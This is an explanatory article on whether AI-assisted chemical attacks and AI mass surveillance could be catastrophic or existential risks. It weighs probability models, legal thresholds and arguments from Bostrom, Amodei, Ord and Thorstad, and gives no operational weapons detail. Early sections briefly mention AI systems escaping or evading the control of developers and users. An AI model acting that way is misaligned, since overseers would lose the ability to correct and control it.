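# AI misuse as a catastrophic risk: chemical weapons, mass surveillance and the existential argument

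## What counts as misuse, a catastrophe and an existential risk

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to harm people or violate their rights. The literature calls those who do this malicious actors, and they may be individuals, criminal gangs, terrorist groups, companies or states. Much misuse is ordinary crime with a new tool, such as fraud with a cloned voice. Using AI for chemical weapons or mass surveillance could do far more harm. A chemical attack kills or injures people quickly and in one place, whereas surveillance may kill nobody but is dangerous because of the power it gives to whoever runs it. People disagree about whether either belongs among the existential risks, alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics, partly because they disagree about what the term means.

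### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI (systems such as chatbots, which can do many kinds of task) into three groups. Misuse means that somebody deliberately uses a system to cause harm. Malfunctions occur when a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market, arise from the wide use of AI across society.

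Misuse means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Malfunctions include accidents and loss of control. If a chatbot invents medical advice that harms a patient, that is an accident, because nobody intended the harm. Loss of control is a more extreme malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) brings out a second difference between misuse and accidents. AI contributes to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack by doing its task well, whereas it causes an accident by doing its task badly. Better engineering therefore makes accidents rarer but doesn't protect against misuse, and can make it worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this point in *Misalignment or misuse?* about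 future AI with human-level general intelligence. A system that faithfully pursues its users' goals is less likely to escape control, but it serves users with terrible goals just as faithfully. They think many current techniques for making AI do what people want plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they see no reason in principle why every such technique must.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. If a person instructed an AI system to evade human control, the misuse would cause the loss of control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. This definition covers a stranger who tricks a commercial chatbot, but not a government that builds its own system to watch its citizens, because there the developer and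 the user want the same thing. The wider definition, use that harms people or violates their rights, covers both.

Intent can also be hard to establish. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described in other publications, counts a risk as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Of its entries on the concentration of power, 35% presented the risk as intentional, 33% presented it as unintentional, and the rest fit neither category. If a city installs cameras to catch thieves and uses them ten years later to find protesters, the harm would be hard to classify as either intentional or unintentional.

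### The chain from intent to harm

A chemical attack needs several things to go right for the attacker. Somebody has to intend it, know how to do it, obtain the materials and equipment, and carry it out. The defences, from customs checks to emergency medicine, then have to fail. A break at any link stops the attack or limits it, so a rough model multiplies the links together, each probability taken on the assumption that the earlier links have held:

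P(harm) = P(intent) × P(knowledge) × P(materials) × P(execution) × P(defences fail)

In an invented example, one in ten people who already have the intent acquires the knowledge, one in ten of those gets the materials, one in ten of those manages the execution, and defences fail half the time. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 2,000. If AI supplied the knowledge to all of them, the chance would rise tenfold, to 1 in 200, and 199 attempts in 200 would still fail. Someone could accurately quote the tenfold rise to alarm people or the high failure rate to reassure them. How much either fact matters depends on how many people try and how bad one success would be.

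AI changes the knowledge link most directly. The *International AI Safety Report* says that current systems can generate instructions, troubleshoot procedures and fit scattered public information to a user's situation faster than an internet search allows. AI also affects part of the execution link by providing some kinds of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The report says that AI systems can do this when they help a user over live video, for instance. AI can give advice about materials but cannot supply them, and some experts cited in the report argue that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. AI affects intent and defences mostly indirectly, through propaganda and better detection respectively.

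A trained chemist almost certainly has the necessary knowledge already, so AI can save them time but teach them little. A novice could learn more from AI but would still face every other step. Researchers still disagree about which of the two AI mainly helps.

The usual measure of AI's contribution is uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other tools available. An uplift study gives one group an AI system and another group only a baseline tool, such as the internet, and compares their results on the same task. Uplift depends on the baseline. If novices succeed 1% of the time with a search engine and 3% of the time with a new model, the model's uplift is two percentage points, or a tripling. But if a model that anyone can already download gives the same help, releasing the new one adds almost no danger. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this added danger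 marginal risk.

### What makes a chemical a weapon

The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, defines them by purpose. Its text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Many industrial chemicals meet that definition. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement. Munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, even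 when empty.

The same chemical can therefore be factory stock in one building and a weapon in another, depending on its purpose. Inspectors cannot observe purpose directly, but they can notice that a laboratory has ten tonnes of a chemical when it needs only ten grams. A question to a chatbot gives less evidence of purpose, since a pharmacologist and a poisoner may ask the same one about toxicity. People call chemical knowledge dual use because it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

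A small release of a biological weapon can in principle grow into a pandemic because pathogens infect, replicate and spread, as 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* emphasises. Chemicals do not replicate, so an attacker who wants to reach more people with a chemical weapon needs more of it.

### What makes surveillance mass surveillance

Mass surveillance means monitoring a whole population or community rather than named suspects. A government or company first collects data, such as calls, messages, camera footage, payments and locations. It then links each record to a person, for example by matching a face in the footage to an identity photograph. Next, it analyses the records to pick out people of interest, such as everyone who attended a certain meeting. Finally, it acts on the result by questioning people, detaining them, refusing them a permit, or just letting them know that someone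 is watching.

Digital devices made the first step, collection, easy well before the present generation of AI. Analysis remained slow, because the police learn nothing from a recording until someone listens to it, and listening takes about as long as the recording itself. If the phones in a country of 10 million people each day yielded ten minutes of recorded talk per person, the state would have roughly 1.7 million hours of sound to review daily. With eight-hour shifts, that would take more than 200,000 listeners, about one for every 48 inhabitants, and messages and video would need still more staff. A government in that position had to choose whom to listen to, and the shortage of analysts' time protected everyone else, whatever the law allowed.

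A state that wants to watch everyone typically already has the intent, the equipment and the legal power, but it used to lack the labour. That shortage protected people, and software that transcribes speech, recognises faces and summarises text removes much of the protection. A would-be poisoner gets help from AI at a different point.

### How large is a catastrophe?

Who causes a harm is a separate question from how large the harm is, but classifications sometimes merge the two. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts "Misuse and Criminal Risks" in one class and "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" in another, with loss of control listed first in the second. A reader could infer that misuse is inherently the smaller problem, but that claim needs evidence beyond the classification itself.

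California's Senate Bill 53, a law on developers of the largest AI models, sets the lowest of the well-known thresholds (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Since serious injuries count, an attack could meet the threshold without killing anyone. Information does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, an exclusion that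 reflects the idea of uplift. The list does not include surveillance, and the law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked specialists and practised forecasters about threats to humanity. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, as Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 800 million deaths, some 16 million times the Californian figure. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results,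 probably nothing in recorded history would qualify. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, by the essay's figures, but they took decades. The tournament defined extinction separately, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

Other researchers set the threshold in between. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate harms on a five-step scale. The top step, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of comparable weight, such as "authoritarian lock-in", a tyranny that nobody can undo. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

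Existential risk is a different kind of concept, because it measures what happens to the future and not only the body count. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the obvious definition, human extinction, and finds it too narrow. It leaves out a nuclear war after which civilisation never recovers, and a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the whole world and keeps most future people in misery. She therefore uses extinction as a yardstick. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if

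expected loss from the event > α × expected loss from immediate, painless extinction

where the loss is a loss in the value of humanity's future and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would accept 50%. The definition inherits a dispute, since some ethical theories deny that early extinction would be enormously bad. She expects that even people who hold such theories would see a worldwide tyranny as a catastrophe of this order.

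Two hypothetical cases show how much these measures differ. In one, a terrorist group kills 60 people with a chemical weapon after getting expert-level help from an AI model. In the other, a regime uses AI surveillance to take over the world permanently and without bloodshed.

| Measure | Attack that kills 60 | Permanent, bloodless world tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: more than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Passes | Fails |
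| Saeri and colleagues: over 1 million deaths, $100 billion, or an intangible equivalent | Fails | Passes |
| Persuasion Tournament: a tenth of humanity dead within five years | Fails | Fails |
| Greaves: loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future | Fails | Passes, if most lives under it are bad enough |

The attack counts as a catastrophe under California's definition, but its death toll is "substantial" on Saeri and colleagues' scale, which is below "severe". It would be horrific for one city but would barely change humanity's long-run prospects. Ten thousand times as many deaths would be 600,000, still short of the one-million threshold. Even the tournament's 800 million deaths would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

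A world dictatorship meets Greaves's definition only if it is permanent or does lasting damage of another kind. One that fell after forty years without such damage would be dreadful but would not qualify. People living under a dictatorship might be unable to tell whether it was permanent. Greaves imagines a regime that AI has made impossible to overthrow, where only the inner circle knows this and everyone else keeps hoping and organising. On her preferred account, the catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, even if nobody outside the circle ever finds out.

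## Could a weapons attack end or cripple humanity? The theoretical argument

No weapons attack has ever come close to wiping out humanity, so the case that AI could make such an attack possible is mostly theoretical. Very few people want to kill as many others as they can, very few have the skill to do it, and so far hardly anyone has had both. If a technology spread the skill widely, humanity's safety would depend on how few people wanted to use it.

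### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

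Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard and expensive to produce. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Secrecy would not have worked for long, because other physicists would have made the same discovery, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each have destroyed at least one city.

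The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably detect and stop everyone who plans an attack, and the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need all countries to cooperate. People's motives in that condition also vary so widely that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

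He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He deliberately sets this threshold below existential catastrophe, for which he defines a separate version of the hypothesis. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The remedy he discusses, surveillance of everyone everywhere, has its own dangers.

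The danger from a weapon depends on both how easy it is to make and how much it destroys. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. A world is vulnerable in this way if people can cause moderate harm extremely easily, or extreme harm moderately easily.

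In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies the argument to AI and suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. A sufficiently capable AI system could give the loner the expert's skill, and Amodei expects that sooner or later someone would use it. He worries most by far about biology, but says much of his reasoning also applies to chemical weapons.

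Robin Hanson (2018), replying to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to individuals and small groups, and warns against relying too heavily on governance as the solution. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings such as Amodei's rest on limited evidence, since nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack.

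### A million capable people

The claim that someone will eventually attack has a simple mathematical core. Suppose that N people are able to carry out an attack and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of doing so in a given year. Then

P(at least one attack in a year) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

With a million capable people and a one-in-a-million chance for each, Np is 1 and the yearly chance of an attack is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Over five years, the chance rises to more than 99%. If only a thousand people had the ability, the yearly chance would be 0.1%. Giving a thousand times as many people the ability would therefore turn an event expected once in a thousand years into one expected every year, even if nobody became more violent.

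Real people do not decide independently, because a war or a new ideology can move many of them at once, and one attack can inspire another. Suppose that nobody is inclined to attack in nine years out of ten, and that in the tenth year each of the million people has a ten-in-a-million chance of attacking. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of any attack in a given year drops from 63% to about 10%, and there are about ten attacks in each bad year. Bostrom expects some imitation, because a first attack would make the method famous. But governments would also respond to that attack by restricting materials and watching suspects, which would make later attacks harder.

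The figure for motive is invented, and nobody knows the true one. If it were one in a hundred million, the yearly chance of an attack would fall to 1%. Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, argue that among 8 billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They also point out that an individual would find it much harder than a group to do harm on that scale, and that the members of a group usually have to share the motive. Only a few ideologies could provide that motive. One is the belief that a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can follow, and another is the extreme environmentalist view that humanity is a disease of the planet. A third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, an ethical theory concerned with minimising suffering, under which ending all human life could count as kind. Kallenborn and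 Ackerman have not seen any violent group explicitly adopt this third view.

Most terrorists have goals that total destruction would defeat. *Who shapes global risk?* gives the example of rebels fighting an authoritarian regime in their own country, who have no use for a weapon that would kill the people they hope to free. The need to recruit a group is also a protection, but an AI system could weaken it by doing the work of four colleagues a lone attacker would otherwise need.

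Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that bad actors may not use the means to attack even when they have them. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months. A biological weapon might infect its maker, and it doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. He thinks attacks probably won't start as soon as they become widely possible. But he thinks it would be reckless to rely on this, because even if the motive is very rare, it only has to arise once.

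The 63% also counts attempts, many of which fail. If one in 200 succeeded, as in the invented example of the chain from intent to harm, the chance of a successful attack would be 0.5% a year, and still 22% over fifty years. Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*. They consider biological weapons difficult to make, and she concludes that near-term AI may not change that as much as people expect.

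The formula leaves out the size of the attack, so even with perfect estimates of N, p and the success rate, it treats an attack that kills three people the same as one that kills three billion. The chance of at least one success is nearly all that matters for a weapon that could end civilisation in a single use, but the number of successes matters just as much if each use kills a limited number of people.

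### Why chemical attacks do not add up to extinction

Since chemicals do not replicate, an attacker who wants twice as many victims must deliver very roughly twice as much. Contaminated victims can injure those who treat them, but the amount of poison does not grow after the release. A disease can spread from one person to about a billion in thirty rounds of infection if each infected person infects two more and immunity and countermeasures do not slow it.

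The cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, by Kallenborn and Ackerman's count. The table below shows how many attacks it would take to reach the Persuasion Tournament's catastrophe threshold of 800 million deaths within five years, if every attack succeeded and killed the same number of people.

| Deaths per attack | Attacks needed to kill 800 million | Pace over five years |
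|---|---|---|
| 13 | 62 million | 34,000 a day |
| 1,300 | 620,000 | 340 a day |
| 13,000 | 62,000 | 34 a day |
| 1.3 million | 620 | one every three days |

An attack a thousand times as deadly as the one in Tokyo would kill 260 times as many people as the 50-person threshold in California's law. But it would take 62,000 such attacks to kill a tenth of humanity, and about 92,000 to reach Bostrom's 15%.

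If a million people were capable of an attack and each had a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one out in a given year, there would be about one attack a year, and 62,000 attacks would take 62,000 years. For that many attacks to happen in five years at the same rate per person, about 12 billion people would need to be capable, which is more than the world's population. If 100 million people were capable, each would need a yearly chance of attacking of about one in 8,000, more than a hundred times the original figure. Bostrom's reasoning about easy nuclear weapons works because each attacker destroys a city, so a few hundred attackers are enough. Only the last row of the table resembles that case, and it assumes attacks 100,000 times as deadly as the one in Tokyo.

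One attack is a weak basis for an average, and a competent attacker could kill many more people than Aum did. But the calculation also understates the difficulty in some ways. It assumes that the ten-thousandth attack succeeds as easily as the first, although by then governments would have seized stocks and people would have learned to protect themselves. Extinction would be harder still, since the attackers would have to reach remote islands and survivors in hiding. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that, of the existing weapons that could threaten humanity directly, only those based on biotechnology are even plausibly within terrorists' reach.

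### Routes from a chemical attack to a larger disaster

The arithmetic covers only people killed by the chemical itself in attacks by small groups. Several replies are based on deaths from other causes or attacks by larger actors.

A state can produce and deliver far more than a cult can, so the Tokyo death toll may be a poor guide to deaths in a war. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, considers states more likely than terrorists to control AI systems that can create new weapons of mass destruction. It puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at one in three, and thinks such a war would be more likely to end in extinction if the combatants had these new weapons. A state's larger supply matters, because a long chemical war against unprotected cities could conceivably kill millions. But the attacker would still have to deliver the weapon city by city, and a nuclear-armed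 state already has a quicker way to destroy a country. States also have their own chemists, so knowledge from AI would probably help them less than it would help a novice.

Samuel Martin also treats war as the greatest danger from misuse. For the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, examines eight military technologies that advanced AI could improve:

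- bioweapons and cyberattacks, which he expects to be dangerous soonest
- autonomous drones, automated command and control, and faster weapons research
- advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and orbital weapons, which he places furthest off

Chemical weapons are not on the list, although faster weapons research could presumably produce new ones. Martin does advise AI laboratories against directing research towards technologies that could contribute to new weapons, such as the automated discovery of compounds.

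A small attack could also set off a large war. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe how terrorists might attack a nuclear-armed state and plant evidence implicating a rival. They think even a sizeable or symbolic attack with conventional weapons might lead to a nuclear exchange if the two states were already close to war. A chemical attack could presumably do the same. The plan would work only if leaders reacted in particular ways at a particular moment, which makes it unreliable.

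Escalation to nuclear war could still be a larger existential risk than the chemical itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one large chemical attack in 1,000 set off a full nuclear war, and that one such war in ten became an existential catastrophe. Each attack would then carry a risk of 1 in 10,000, far higher than the chance that the chemical alone killed everybody. This gives governments an extra reason to prevent chemical attacks. But the existential danger comes from the nuclear arsenals, which would do nearly all of the killing, and a bombing or an assassination could start the same war.

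Social collapse is another possibility. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "systemic harm" for attacks that unintentionally leave the world less able to deal with other threats. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, for example, frightened governments might ban the research they would need against a later natural pandemic. They might focus their money and attention on terrorism and neglect everything else, or respond with repression that provokes more attacks. Terrorists could also sabotage a defence against another disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, endangering everyone without directly killing anybody. Such sabotage might need only modest skill, but it would matter only if an asteroid were already on its way.

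Martin develops a scenario of this type, which he names "21st Century Visigoths". In it, cheap and destructive weapons spread to huge numbers of people, and terrorists use AI-powered persuasion to recruit experts. If civilisation collapsed, the same weapons would threaten any attempt to rebuild it. On his ten-point scales he gives the scenario 5 for plausibility and 8 for severity, where 10 would mean certain existential catastrophe. He says the scores are initial intuitions, and he has doubts about both. He sees little reason to think that any human actor wants everyone dead. He also finds no weapon that spreads easily, can do catastrophic damage worldwide and has no bottleneck in the supply of materials. Chemical weapons do have that bottleneck. The decisive event in his scenario is a pandemic that kills more than half of humanity.

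Past disasters also suggest that societies can lose large numbers of people without collapsing permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* estimates existential risks, writes that the great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50% of the population of whole regions, and that civilisation there faltered but recovered. Today's societies depend more on one another and might collapse more easily. Even so, to cause permanent collapse, a chemical campaign that killed one person in a thousand would have to do lasting damage that plagues killing one in three did not.

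Kallenborn and Ackerman describe another form of overreaction, in which governments adopt universal surveillance after a terrorist attack and authoritarians later take it over. The resulting tyranny, if permanent, could meet Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe even if the chemical attack that served as the pretext for surveillance killed very few people.

### Agents that nobody has discovered yet

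All of this assumes that future chemical weapons will work much like past ones. 80,000 Hours warns that nobody can predict every dangerous technology AI might help to create, and notes that physicists first theorised nuclear weapons only twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. It cites Ord's estimate of a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 from "unforeseen anthropogenic risks", human-made dangers that nobody has yet identified. That estimate covers every kind of unknown technology, with no separate probability for chemicals.

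Confident calculations can also be badly wrong. Bostrom gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. It contributed a great deal, and the yield was 15 megatons.

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analyse this kind of error. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

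P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

If someone estimates a risk at one in a billion, but their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the possibility of a flaw may contribute far more to the total risk than the estimate itself. The same applies to the table of chemical attacks, which does not show that the chance of extinction is astronomically small.

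But greater toxicity alone would not let a new agent escape the limit that the arithmetic depends on, because the poison would still have to reach each victim. An agent ten times as toxic might at most kill 130 people where the old one killed 13, and killing a tenth of humanity would then take 6 million attacks. A single release could kill hundreds of millions only if the agent multiplied by itself or somehow reached the whole planet. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider hypothetical machines that copy themselves, and Amodei discusses "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, which he fears could crowd out other life. These are dangers from nanotechnology and biology. Of these replies, only the one about an unknown agent involves a chemical that could itself threaten humanity's survival, and nobody has shown that such a chemical is possible.

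### Chemistry as a warning about pathogens

Another argument is that AI's abilities in chemistry are a sign of what it could do in other fields. If an AI system can guide a novice through making a dangerous chemical, it may soon be able to do the same with a pathogen. 80,000 Hours reasons this way in its section on bioweapons, where it cites an experiment in which researchers used drug-discovery software to design toxic molecules as part of its evidence that AI could help people design worse pathogens.

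The stakes are higher for biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on how growing AI capabilities would affect the danger. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

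Some of AI's help with chemistry, such as finding scattered papers or explaining why a procedure failed, would carry over to biology. Growing a living agent takes different practical skills from making a chemical, so success in one field is only partial evidence about the other. It makes sense for developers to treat AI's increasing ability in chemistry as an early warning, but this doesn't show that chemical weapons could cause extinction. Even the epidemic in the forecast, with 100,000 deaths, would have to be 8,000 times larger to reach the tournament's threshold.

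### Doubts about the extinction estimates

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity, but that the likelihood is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. They find that a direct attack with an engineered pathogen would depend less on luck than the indirect routes, but would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist group. The indirect routes need much less skill but a rare combination of events. They add that AI may lower the barriers considerably.

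The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical, even about biological weapons, which provide the strongest argument that a weapons attack could cause extinction. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), he examines another of Ord's estimates, a 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 from engineered pandemics. Ord supports it with the record of laboratory escapes, the history of state weapons programmes and growing access to biotechnology. Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they justify an estimate anywhere near 1 in 30.

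Ord says the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height. Thorstad quotes an expert who concluded that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He also notes that researchers have confirmed only one case of a mammal species dying out from disease, a rat on Christmas Island.

Ord, much like Bostrom and Amodei, argues that when a technology reaches thousands or millions of times more people, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to destroy the world. Thorstad replies that this is an argument about motive, and that Ord still has to show that the technology will give anyone the means. He also disputes the motive, saying Ord was wrong to write that Aum Shinrikyo sought the destruction of humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that the cult wanted to start an apocalyptic war from which its leader would emerge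 as a new Christ. They class Aum among groups that wanted to destroy the existing world, and many followers of such groups expected a chosen few to survive and rebuild. A group with that hope would have a reason not to make a weapon that kills everyone.

Readers of the essay reasonably objected that biotechnology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than in 2023, and that today's evidence could not show this in advance. This makes it unsafe to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't by itself justify an estimate as high as 1 in 30. A contributor to the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* adds that Thorstad mostly writes about extinction, and that AI could help someone start a pandemic that kills a great many people even if the risk of extinction remained tiny.

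His demand for an argument about means is even harder to meet for chemical weapons. People who think a pathogen could cause extinction can at least point to contagion, which might spread a single release around the world, but nobody has proposed a comparable mechanism for a chemical.

The case for giving priority to even a tiny chance of extinction rests on the many future lives that depend on avoiding it. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations based on those lives overstate the value of reducing the risk. One of the errors he identifies is ignoring background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. In an invented example where humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to survive about four more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to about five,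 a gain of one century rather than millions of years.

Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction from chemical weapons would add only about four hours to civilisation's expected future. For 8 billion people, that is still about 4 million years of life, which is a good reason to prevent attacks, but other ways of saving lives can offer as much. If the risk in later centuries were only one in 10,000 per century, the same reduction would add about a year, roughly 2,000 times as much. How much a tiny chance of extinction should matter therefore depends heavily on how safe one expects the distant future to be.

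## Could surveillance make a tyranny permanent? The theoretical argument

Humanity could survive in full and still lose nearly all of its future. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls this an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues but is locked into a terrible form. Some dystopias might persist because people who all hate them cannot coordinate an escape, and others because most people have come to want them. In a third kind, which Ord calls an enforced dystopia, some people want the tyranny and impose it on the rest. AI surveillance could make this third kind easier to maintain.

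### How bad, and for how long

A tyranny that kills nobody can meet Greaves's definition of an existential catastrophe only if it is both very bad and very long. Roughly,

share of value lost = share of the future under the regime × share of value lost while it rules

If a world regime took up 99% of humanity's future and made life 60% less valuable than it would have been, about 59% of the future's value would be lost. That exceeds the 50% threshold Greaves would accept but falls short of the 90% she suggests. A regime that took up a tenth of the future could destroy at most a tenth of its value, however cruel it was, unless it did damage that outlasted it.

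A secure regime might not be especially cruel. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan writes that twentieth-century totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians, but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. Rulers who only wanted to keep their positions could be milder, and with good surveillance they could arrest one organiser instead of terrorising a whole district, as an older regime would have done. Life under them might be tolerable, which would weaken the claim that their permanent rule would be as bad as extinction.

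*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a reason to worry about even a mild regime if it is permanent. People today reject many moral views that were common in the past, and their descendants may reject some of today's. If a regime had permanently fixed the values of the 1960s, nobody could have corrected them. A permanent regime could therefore do great harm by preserving an injustice that its rulers do not recognise.

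### How tyrannies have ended

In *New Data Set*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) tracked 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the formal or informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy, so a regime can outlive its leader. The Islamic extremists who assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat hoped to end his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, from the same inner circle, quickly took over and the regime continued. Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy.

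A revolt usually begins with people who don't know how many others would join them. By searching messages and location records automatically, the police could find the organisers before the first march, and people who expected this might never try. But once a million people are in the street, a ruler needs obedient soldiers and loyal officials to disperse them. He might learn through surveillance that his elites are wavering, but surveillance cannot make them loyal. Tunisia's dictator, Zine Ben Ali, fled in 2011 after weeks of protests, and military and civilian elites who had supported him then cooperated to move the country towards democracy.

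Coup plotters are easier to watch than a population, because they are few and the ruler already knows most of the people who could command troops. AI surveillance could probably prevent many coups, but it would also give great power to whoever ran it. In 1979, South Korea's intelligence chief killed President Park Chung-hee, and within two months the head of military security had led a coup.

Surveillance does little to prevent change that the rulers themselves want. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, examined more than 1,900 regimes of all kinds and found that the two most common ways for a regime to end were a coup and a transformation guided by the people in power. Hardliners could use decades of recorded conversations to keep likely reformers out of high office, but they would still have to recognise those reformers early, and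 rulers can change their minds after taking power.

Domestic surveillance does not stop a foreign army. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before military defeat ended it, as Caplan notes in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. He also gives examples in which a ruler's death eased the repression. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives.

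*The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion on Caplan's blog Bet On It, suggests that these successors may be milder because a founding dictator removes everyone nearly as ruthless as himself. North Korea may be an exception because its ruling family can choose and train its own heirs. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) find that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he has concentrated great power in his own hands. Surveillance could help a chosen heir watch his rivals during the handover, but it could not make him competent or keep him committed to the old order.

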